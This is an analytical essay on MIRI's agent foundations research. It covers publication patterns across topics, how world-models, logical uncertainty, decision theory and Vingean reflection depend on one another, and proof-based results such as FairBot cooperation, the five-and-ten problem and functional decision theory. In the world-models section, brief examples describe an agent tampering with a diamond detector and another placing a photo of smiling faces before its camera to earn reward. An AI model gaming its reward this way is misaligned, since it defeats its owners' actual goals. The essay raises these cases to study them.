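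The annual conference on artificial general intelligence, whose proceedings Springer published, accepted a MIRI paper on Vingean reflection in 2014, one each on decision theory and world-models in 2015, and one on logical uncertainty in 2016. So world-model research had a venue, and it was the same one that accepted MIRI's decision theory work. The fifth AI conference paper, on the grain of truth problem, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which MIRI described as a top conference in the field.

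None of the three journal articles is about world-models, but this is weak evidence for the publishability explanation. World-models make up only 9% of the papers, so zero articles out of three is the most likely result even if editors had no preference. Journals were also slow to publish. Andrew Critch released his paper on cooperation between programs with limited computing power in 2016, and *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Kosoy and Alexander Appel released their paper on "optimal estimators", an approach to logical uncertainty, in 2016, and MIRI lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics* with the date 2020.

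The agenda's supporting papers make a fairer comparison, because each introduced one topic. An abridged version of the decision theory paper appeared at a conference, and the papers on corrigibility and value learning appeared at workshops. The papers on world-models, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection remained technical reports. MIRI's *Revisions* page, which tracks edited papers, includes a June 2016 version of the world-models report, but MIRI lists no venue for it. By this measure, world-models did badly, but no worse than logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, on which MIRI wrote far more.

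These counts don't show what editors would have accepted, because MIRI's lists leave out papers that were rejected or never submitted. They also don't show whether a researcher decided against writing a paper on ontology identification because it seemed unlikely to be published.

### Two papers on functional decision theory

Decision theory was the topic that most obviously already had an audience among philosophers. Two papers with overlapping authors argue for *functional decision theory*, which says that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

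Soares and Ben Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017. They edited it for publication in November 2019, and it appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020 (volume 117, issue 5, pages 237–266). The journal version lists Levinstein first, but MIRI's publication list still has Soares first and keeps the paper under 2017. Counting by journal year therefore places the paper three years later than counting by first release.

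*Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out as a preprint in 2017. It's the more systematic of the two, since it defines the theory, works through its advice in a series of decision problems and compares it with causal and evidential decision theory. MIRI lists no journal for it and still presents it only as a preprint in *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a later web page on the institute's research.

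The other papers MIRI put under reliable agent design on that page are *Logical Induction*, the paper on the grain of truth problem, and Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on a theorem prover that can reason about its own soundness. If MIRI meant to show one paper for each of the four problems, it used a paper on game theory to represent world-models.

The Damascus paper is the only one of the 43 in a philosophy journal. Access to such journals and Levinstein's knowledge of academic philosophy may have helped that paper, but one article in 2020 is a poor explanation for ten papers since 2010. Five of those ten predate the agenda, and four of the five remained preprints or working documents.

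### Unpublished results and forum posts

Finished papers may be a poor guide to how much work people did. MIRI's review of 2015 includes four sets of unpublished results, three of them about decision theory. Fallenstein had results on "modal universes", which represent decision problems in the logic of provability, Garrabrant and four others on logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory. The fourth set was Kosoy's work on optimal estimators. If each set counted as a paper, decision theory and logical uncertainty would each have five for that year, leaving aside the oracle papers.

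Some of this work did become papers, two on functional decision theory and one on Kosoy's estimators. No title on MIRI's list up to 2020 mentions modal universes or logical counterfactuals, although MIRI had said in its review that one or two papers on its modal work were in progress. In its review of 2016, MIRI still reported a large backlog of decision theory results to write up. Some of the remaining results were negative. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture connecting counterfactuals with proof length, he and others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. Researchers learn from such work, but it takes time and rarely leads to a paper.

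MIRI left more work unwritten in decision theory than in any other topic, even though decision theory had an old literature, journals and an interested profession. If MIRI had chosen topics mainly for their chances of publication, it would presumably have written these results up sooner, so this evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the publishability explanation. The gap between decision theory and world-models is also probably wider in effort than in papers, at least for 2015, because MIRI listed no unpublished results specifically about world-models.

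Much of the unfinished work appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public discussion site for alignment researchers that MIRI launched in 2015. In its research guide, MIRI told newcomers to pick a topic, learn it well and then try contributing to it on the forum. MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts there in 2015, compared with twelve papers in the review for that year. Post counts for each problem would be a much better test than the paper counts, but MIRI did not divide the posts by topic.

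MIRI mentioned some of the year's forum posts by title. It named three under the joint heading for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, and described all three as work on logical uncertainty. It named four under decision theory and four under Vingean reflection. It also linked to a digest of posts on reflective oracles, which have some bearing on naturalized induction, but it named no post about ontology identification. If world-model papers were scarce because the work was hard to publish, the missing work should have appeared on the forum. MIRI named only a small fraction of the posts, however, so there may have been more work on world-models than these titles suggest.

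## Whether the four problems depend on one another

Soares and Fallenstein may have put the four problems under one heading because they thought nobody could solve some of them without solving the others. The easiest way to test whether the problems depend on one another is to follow a single agent through all four. Suppose a program runs a factory with a press that turns graphite into diamond, and its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, an example Soares used. The program's computer stands next to the press, so the program has to model its own computer as part of the world.

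### The diamond program

At the start, the program doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it needs a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before seeing any evidence. The prior must include worlds that contain the program's own computer. Otherwise, the program could model the computer only as matter outside itself. Circuit boards contain carbon, so it might feed its own boards into the press and expect to go on choosing pressures afterwards.

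Writing such a prior requires defining what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" the program, and Soares reported that intuitions about this were difficult to formalize. The prior must also cover the real world even if present-day physics is mistaken, as Newton's was. Scoring the program's predictions is harder than in Solomonoff's model, where the predictor cannot act. The diamond program could improve its predictions by building new sensors, or by making the factory so monotonous that little is left to predict. Soares left open whether the program should get credit for either.

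Once the program has a good model, it must find the diamond in that model. The owners can't just reward high readings on a diamond detector, because the program could tamper with the detector. Soares gave the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces, so it puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. The goal therefore has to refer to things in the model. That is fairly easy if the model lists atoms, but the patterns in a quantum model may correspond to atoms in a convoluted way, with many borderline cases.

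Next, the program considers a new pressure schedule. Its physics determines whether the carbon will become diamond, but the full calculation would take far too long, so the program needs a probability for the result of a calculation it can write down but not finish. This is logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan, the effects of running software or the implications of an observation.

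The program then has to compare the new schedule with the old one. The usual method treats the outcome as a function of the action and picks the action with the highest value. MIRI pointed out that this assumes the action and the outcome can be separated. But the program's model includes the computer it runs on, so a complete model already implies which schedule the program will choose. The other schedule has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined.

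*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example in which leaving the program a little uncertain about its own choice fails. In the factory version, the program almost always picks the worse schedule, and picks the better one only if cosmic rays have damaged its hardware. When it considers the better schedule, it infers that it must be damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the better schedule looks bad for a reason that has nothing to do with diamond.

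Causal reasoning avoids this by treating the choice as a single point in a diagram of causes and effects, cutting that point off from whatever normally determines it, and setting it to each option in turn. But an accurate model of the factory contains transistors instead of such a point. If the designers replace the transistors with a single point, they may lose information that matters, such as how much heat each choice generates.

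Finally, the program could write a faster program to run the press. It can't check everything this successor would do, so it needs general reasons to trust it. The successor may also model physics differently, so somebody would have to identify diamond again in the new model. And the program will decide whether to hand over control using its own decision theory, which may be a poor guide. Soares and Fallenstein described a causal reasoner that is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. It would rewrite itself to cooperate before being copied, because both copies would inherit the change. Once it has been copied, each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own and refuses to make the same improvement.

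### Testing each dependency

A finished diamond program would need answers to all of these problems, but that is a weak kind of dependence. A car also needs both an engine and brakes, but engineers can design them separately. Soares and Fallenstein made a stronger claim, that a theory of logical uncertainty "seems necessary" both to formalize the problem of naturalized induction and to produce a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. They left that sentence unchanged in the later version of the agenda.

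The table lists this claim with the other links that they stated or that follow from their examples.

| Dependency | Stated by | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction needs logical uncertainty | Soares and Fallenstein | Well for solving the problem, less well for stating it |
| Decision theory needs logical uncertainty | Soares and Fallenstein | For predicting similar programs, but not clearly for the central puzzle |
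| Vingean reflection needs logical uncertainty | Soares and Fallenstein | Well in the end, but work can start in formal logic |
| Logical uncertainty benefits from Vingean reflection | Soares and Fallenstein | Plausible, as help and not as a requirement |
| World-models need decision theory | Soares | Well for agents that act, not for those that only predict |
| Decision theory needs world-models | Soares | Well for a real agent, but researchers can assume the answer |
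| Vingean reflection needs decision theory | Implied by the copying example | Well when the agent itself chooses its successor |
| Value learning needs ontology identification | Soares and Fallenstein | Well |

The best argument for the first row is Soares's example of a predictor with a limited running time, which rules out every world that contains the predictor itself. To avoid this, the diamond program must give probabilities to worlds that it cannot compute. But this is an argument about solutions, and Soares presented it as one. It doesn't show that formalizing the *problem* requires a theory of logical uncertainty. Solomonoff stated his problem without explaining how a limited reasoner should approach it. Someone might similarly define which worlds contain the diamond program and how to score it, and leave for later how a small computer could score well. *Naturalized Induction*, a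 page on the Alignment Forum, treats logical uncertainty as a different way to approach choosing a prior, not as a prerequisite.

A theory of logical uncertainty would not be sufficient either, because it could assign good probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations without explaining what it means for a Turing machine to embed a program.

For counterfactuals, Soares and Fallenstein asserted the dependency without a separate argument. One argument for it concerns other programs. Suppose a second factory runs similar software with different code. The diamond program has to estimate how often that software will make the same choice, and its uncertainty is about the result of a calculation. The agenda's question about an opponent that matches the agent 98% of the time involves the same kind of uncertainty. A weaker argument is that a program that has not finished deciding is uncertain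 about its own output, so it can give each schedule a positive probability. The cosmic-ray example is an objection to this repair.

The two problems also look alike because both involve logically impossible worlds, which Soares and Fallenstein called "impossible possibilities" in their account of logical uncertainty. A reasoner under logical uncertainty discards such a world on finding a contradiction in it. But a reasoner who asks what would have happened under the other schedule has to keep the world in mind even after proving that the program will never choose that schedule. This reasoner would face the same puzzle even with unlimited computing power, and so no logical uncertainty.

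Soares and Fallenstein also worked on decision theory before they had a theory of logical uncertainty. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, they tried one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. It therefore seems too strong to call a theory of logical uncertainty necessary for the core of decision theory, though a real agent would need both theories. Logical induction, published in 2016, made it possible to test these claims against an actual theory of logical uncertainty.

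Vingean reflection is nearly a special case of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in a footnote that an agent with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They kept the topic separate because human designers make mistakes, and reasoning about successors is important enough that they wanted to verify it specifically. They thought that studying successors before having a general theory could show what the theory needed to handle, though they admitted it might seem premature. Many of the obstacles that Gödel's results create in formal logic had reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic, which gave them some evidence that this work would be useful to a general theory.

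World-models and decision theory depend on each other. In Soares's game with the box of ten prizes, an agent's score depends on what it "could have done", such as whether it could have cracked the box without overheating. Working that out requires locating the agent in its world, which is a world-model problem, and then reasoning about actions it didn't take, which is a decision theory problem.

Researchers can break this circle more easily by starting with decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* assumes that the set of available actions is given, and later makes the same assumption about observations. This left Soares and Fallenstein with a smaller problem they could work on immediately, which was how to evaluate each action. Naturalized induction has no equivalent shortcut, because locating the agent in its world is a large part of the problem. The link between the problems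 therefore supports both grouping them together and explaining the uneven output by tractability.

### Ontology identification and value learning

Ontology identification fits least well with the others. Embedding an agent in its environment makes naturalized induction and logical counterfactuals difficult, but ontology identification would be difficult without it. The diamond program would have to find diamond in its model even if its computer stood outside the world. Soares introduced the trouble with goals about observations by imagining an agent cleanly separated from its environment.

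The closest link is with value learning, which the agenda puts under a different heading. Suppose the factory's owners can't define diamond and decide to teach the program by example. If they label objects in the program's model, the labels may stop making sense when the program adopts a new theory of physics. If they label photographs, the program must first work out which objects in its model the photographs show, and then learn which outcomes the owners want. Soares and Fallenstein thought this would probably require better ways of building *multi-level world models*, which describe the same world at several levels, such as particles, crystals and jewellery. The first technical problem they list under value learning is how to build these models from sense data so that ontology identification is possible.

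Another value-learning problem is to model the human operator as a subsystem of the larger world. This is close to naturalized induction, except that the program has to locate a person instead of itself. The division between reliable agents and value learning therefore puts related world-modeling problems in separate categories.

There is still a good reason to keep the two world-model problems together. Soares argued that someone has to be able to inspect each world the prior covers and rate it by the goal. If nobody can find the carbon in those worlds, the prior is useless for making diamond, however well the program predicts with it. MIRI wrote on its research page that it wanted models in which one can locate both the agent's physical state and the outcomes its programmers desire.

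### What follows for perceived centrality

According to the agenda, logical uncertainty is the most central topic because the other three draw on it. MIRI similarly wrote on its research page that the "largest obstacle" to understanding reliable agents might be how little anyone knew about reasoners who are not logically omniscient. It expected that probability theory, decision theory and game theory would all need extending. MIRI also wrote that a satisfactory theory was still missing, so it probably formed this opinion before the 2016 breakthrough. The explanation based on perceived centrality needs early statements like these, and it is consistent with the large number of papers on logical uncertainty that followed the agenda.

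According to the agenda, decision theory depends on logical uncertainty and not the other way round. This gives no reason for MIRI to have published more on decision theory than on world-models. If anything, the dependencies favour world-models, which supply the description of the agent and its environment that decision theory assumes and value learning also needs. MIRI's research page listed realistic world-modelling alongside the other topics as a general problem for reliable agent design, and so gives little sign that MIRI considered it peripheral.

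Waiting for a theory of logical uncertainty may have delayed some early papers on naturalized induction, but it doesn't explain why decision theory wasn't delayed too. Soares and Fallenstein said in the same sentence that naturalized induction and counterfactuals both had to wait for such a theory, yet MIRI had listed seven decision theory papers by the end of 2016. Papers devoted to world-models didn't become more common after the theory arrived either, with none from 2017 to 2020.

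### The regrouping in *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, posted online in 2018 and released as a paper in 2019, starts from an agent's situation instead of a list of missing theories. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* lists four ways an embedded agent differs from one like AIXI. The embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the rest of the world.

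Demski and Garrabrant used the four complications to divide the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, but they warned that the complications are "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, so its output may enter the world at several places. The diamond program faces both difficulties, since its circuit boards are ordinary matter and another factory may run the same code.

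| Problem in the 2014 agenda | Place in *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Naturalized induction | Embedded world-models |
| Ontology identification | Embedded world-models, as "ontological crises" and multi-level modelling |
| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models, with a part in decision theory |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation, with value learning and corrigibility |
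| No separate topic | Subsystem alignment |

*Robust delegation* is the problem of how to hand a task to a more capable agent and still have it do what was wanted. It covers both the diamond program's choice of a successor and the owners' choice to rely on the program. *Embedded Agency* uses *subsystem alignment* for the problem of agents whose parts may work against one another. For example, the diamond program might run a search for better press designs that produces something with aims of its own.

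Only decision theory kept both its name and its separate place. Logical uncertainty became one of the difficulties of fitting a model inside an agent smaller than the world, much as in Soares's argument about naturalized induction. Part of it also appears under decision theory, where Demski and Garrabrant asked how to combine updateless decision theory with reasoning under logical uncertainty. This arrangement is better evidence that logical uncertainty is linked to naturalized induction than that it is a separate foundation for everything else. But logical induction was already two years old when Demski and Garrabrant wrote, so logical uncertainty may also have lost its own heading because it seemed less urgent.

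Moving value learning next to Vingean reflection removed the agenda's boundary between building reliable agents and giving them good goals. Ontology identification stayed with world-models, still separate from value learning, the topic it is most closely connected to.

The new grouping suggests that the problems Soares and Fallenstein identified are related, but that the divisions between them were partly a matter of choice. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* gives "naturalized agency" as the older term for embedded agency, so MIRI's name for one of the world-model problems came to describe the whole subject.

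How the problems are divided also affects the imbalance in publications. If logical uncertainty is counted as part of world-models, the combined topic has thirteen papers up to 2020 and decision theory has ten. After the agenda, the counts are nine and five. On this count, world-models as a whole no longer look neglected. But ten of the thirteen papers are about logical uncertainty, and only two, by de Blanc and Soares, are about finding what a goal refers to in a world-model.

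## Results in decision theory

Researchers who take the agent's available actions as given can reduce the agenda's question about decisions to small games. They write programs that play the games, then prove what the programs will do. Most of MIRI's theorems in decision theory came from one such game, the prisoner's dilemma.

### The dilemma against an exact copy

Two identical programs play with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (betray each other). If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

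*Causal decision theory* compares actions by what they cause. It holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, so each program gets 1 point.

*Evidential decision theory* compares actions by what they are evidence for. This program's copy is certain to make the same choice, so cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1, and an evidential reasoner cooperates.

That seems to favour the evidential theory, but Soares and Fallenstein showed how somebody could take money from a program that follows it. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends the program a letter asking for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the letter.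 Paying is then evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential program expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Programs that pay receive the letter 99.6% of the time, while those that refuse receive it only when the scandal has already happened.

A causal reasoner refuses this demand but gives in to another. Suppose the researcher has a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the program is certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a causal reasoner pays. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus, but would not release it against a program that would refuse to pay.

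Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* deals with these cases by combining two ideas. The first is to choose a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, before taking any observation into account. "Refuse if the virus is out" is the better policy because it keeps the researcher from releasing the virus. The second idea is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm and to suppose that changing this output changes it everywhere the algorithm runs. Against an exact copy, the only possible results are then 2 points each or 1 point each, so the program cooperates even though the copy's score is not part of its goal.

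An agent that chooses policies still needs the idea about algorithms. If the researcher predicts the program's behaviour from an old copy of its source code, a causal reasoner treats the old copy's behaviour as independent of its own choice, so it sees no benefit in a policy of refusing, and pays.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reached the same answers by treating the decision as the output of a function that the copy also computes.

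| Theory | What the agent compares | Exact copy | Scandal letter | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects of each action | Defect | Refuse | Pay |
| Evidential | What each action is evidence for | Cooperate | Pay | Pay |
| Updateless | Policies, wherever the algorithm runs | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse |
| Functional | Outputs of the decision function | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse |

Reaching the answers in the last two rows requires knowing what else would change if the algorithm had a different output. This is obvious when the other program is an exact copy, but much less obvious when its code is different.

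### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

Since the 1980s, economists had considered games in which each program can read the other's source code before it moves. One simple program cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004. The cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code makes both programs defect. Nor can each program run the other to determine its move, because neither would ever finish.

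*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

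The outcome is harder to see when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each program's choice seems to require that the other's be settled first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016) reported in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this match. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first or had an invalid argument for the right one.

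The right answer follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The condition □P → P means only that P is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this condition only for statements it can also prove. If it could prove the condition for the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, it could therefore prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

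The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct S so that it is provably equivalent to □S → P, or "if this sentence has a proof, then P". The argument has four steps:

1. If S has a proof, then so does □S, because Peano arithmetic can check any given proof. Together these yield a proof of P. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
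2. By assumption, it also proves □P → P. Therefore it proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S. So Peano arithmetic has proved S, and it can also prove □S.
4. From □S and □S → P, it proves P.

Now let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues derived cooperation as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So □A → B and □B → A.
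2. It follows that if both A and B have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if there is none. Both find their proofs and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved this result in an unpublished draft. The derivation uses only the rule that each program follows, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages. In some cases, they also cooperate when they search for proofs from different axioms.

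### PrudentBot and the search for a best program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and earn another point. Barasz and colleagues argued against readers who might think FairBot is right to do so, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving any consideration. For example, somebody with a cold could be described as being in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends in return.

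PrudentBot, an improved program, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it and another proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

For the second proof, PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic does not prove falsehoods of this kind, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would be unable to cooperate even with itself.

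With the payoffs given above, three of these programs score as follows:

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its exact copy | Against itself in another language | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs something like PrudentBot's test against another program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because a proof that the agent cooperates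 with FairBot yields a proof that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" reports finding no satisfactory sense in which any modal agent is the best one. For any two modal agents that behave differently, some opponent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no agent does best against everyone. The paper also describes a series of increasingly cautious FairBots. For every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the series beyond which it reaches mutual cooperation with none of the FairBots.

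### Programs with limited computing power

The original FairBot can't run on any computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians knew of versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and they expected their own results to carry over to that case. Critch worked this out for a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters.

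The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly moves from a proof to a proof that this proof exists, which may be longer. If the length grew too quickly, the argument would exceed the program's limit before reaching its conclusion. Critch therefore counted the characters at each step. In his version, P(*k*) is a statement about a number *k*, and *f*(*k*) limits the length of proofs. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves, for every *k*, that P(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then, if *f* grows fast enough, Peano arithmetic proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Critch expected that in a well-designed proof system *f* would only have to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, and a limit of *k* characters grows much faster than that.

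Two of these limited FairBots therefore cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. His theorem shows that a large enough *k* exists but does not give its size, so it leaves open whether a real computer could complete such a search.

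Critch regarded this as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so from a causal point of view either could gain by printing "defect". But a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so this gain is impossible.

A causal theorist can reasonably reply that the choice of program affects the opponent's move, because the opponent reads the source code. Against a FairBot, FairBot earns 2 points and DefectBot earns 1, so a causal reasoner choosing between them would submit FairBot. The two sides disagree only about an agent that reconsiders its move while already running.

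FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Because it follows this fixed rule without working out what would happen if it cooperated or defected, researchers could prove exact theorems about it without a theory of logical counterfactuals. For the same reason, those theorems do not provide such a theory.

Others have continued to study games between programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compared proof-based FairBots with a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, but sometimes cooperates at random so that the simulations end. The two kinds of program can cooperate with each other. In an appendix, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) used Löb's theorem to rederive cooperation between two FairBots as an example of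 a program equilibrium. The cooperating programs in both papers follow fixed rules.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares its options needs to know the result of each one, including those it won't choose. The five-and-ten problem is one of the simplest such comparisons. A program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the rules of the game.

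In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the $5 note it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10 note it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5 note. Otherwise it takes the $10 note. This looks safe, but Löb's theorem makes the program take the $5 note if its search is long enough. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 note it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 note it gets 0":

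1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5 note.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the program's code, which means that it proves □P → P.
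4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5 note.

The theorem that makes FairBots cooperate leads to a bad choice here, although the reasoning is valid. P is true, but only because the program acts on it, and P gives no useful information about what the program would have received for taking the $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant called such a claim a *spurious counterfactual*.

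The order of the search can prevent this failure. Soares and Fallenstein described a proof-based version of updateless decision theory that starts with the best outcome and looks for any option that provably leads to it. If there is none, it considers the next-best outcome. Here it would begin with $10. Suppose it checks the $5 note first. Peano arithmetic could prove that taking this note yields $10 only by proving that the program doesn't take it. But the program would take the note if it found that proof, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the program finds no such proof, checks the $10 note and takes it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that this kind of argument works in general when the procedure is choosing for itself, although no computer could carry out the unlimited search for proofs.

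The same procedure can still fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose a very simple program always chooses Low, although High would give the best outcome and Medium the next best. This program provably doesn't choose Medium, so the statement "if it chooses Medium, it gets the best outcome" is also provable. The procedure may therefore rate Medium as the best choice.

The program's ability to predict others can also be a disadvantage. In a game that Slepnev described, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. A human who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

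*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons to doubt that replacing the demand for proof with a little uncertainty would remove these failures. First, if an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious argument can still succeed within that 95%. Second, giving every action a small probability makes each counterfactual well defined but doesn't make any of them reasonable.

Another idea is to trust only short proofs. To prove something absurd about an action that the program won't take, it seems one must first prove that the program won't take it, which might require a long calculation. A genuine consequence of the action should have a shorter proof. Garrabrant tried to make this connection between proof length and counterfactuals exact in conjectures that Eisenstat refuted. As *Embedded Agency* explains, spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when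 the world becomes harder to predict. The derivation above takes four steps, none of which requires running the program.

### Functional decision theory and the missing graph

Yudkowsky and Soares approached counterfactuals by adapting the diagram, or graph, that causal reasoners use. Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable in it and updates everything downstream. Causal decision theory selects the action *a* with the highest value of

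E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

Here V is the value of the outcome, Act is the agent's physical action, and *x* is what the agent has observed. In functional decision theory, the agent's model also has a variable F(*x*) for the output of its decision function after observation *x*. The agent selects the *a* with the highest value of

E[V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

The change is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. A causal reasoner treats the prediction as fixed, so taking both boxes is always worth another $1,000. In functional decision theory, the prediction depends on the same function as the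 action. On average, taking only the opaque box is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential reasoners also take one box, but they have trouble with the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of functional decision theory smokes if she enjoys it, because the lesion doesn't depend on any prediction of her decision. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and also smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares offered a single rule that recommends both.

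They also described a case in which causal and evidential reasoners both do badly. A driver finds somebody dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in town. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential reasoners would have no reason to pay once in town. They know this beforehand, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so they can promise honestly and get the lift.

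All these answers depend on a graph that shows what would change if the decision function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that the agent already has this graph. They called deriving it from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

An experimenter can study an ordinary cause by changing one variable and observing what follows, but nobody can make a fixed function return a different output for the same input. Researchers could try to trace the function's influence by looking for copies of it, but they might miss copies that are disguised or written in another language. Soares and Fallenstein also considered an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph has to show this partial connection. It must also include programs that never refer to the agent but predict it with an imperfect model.

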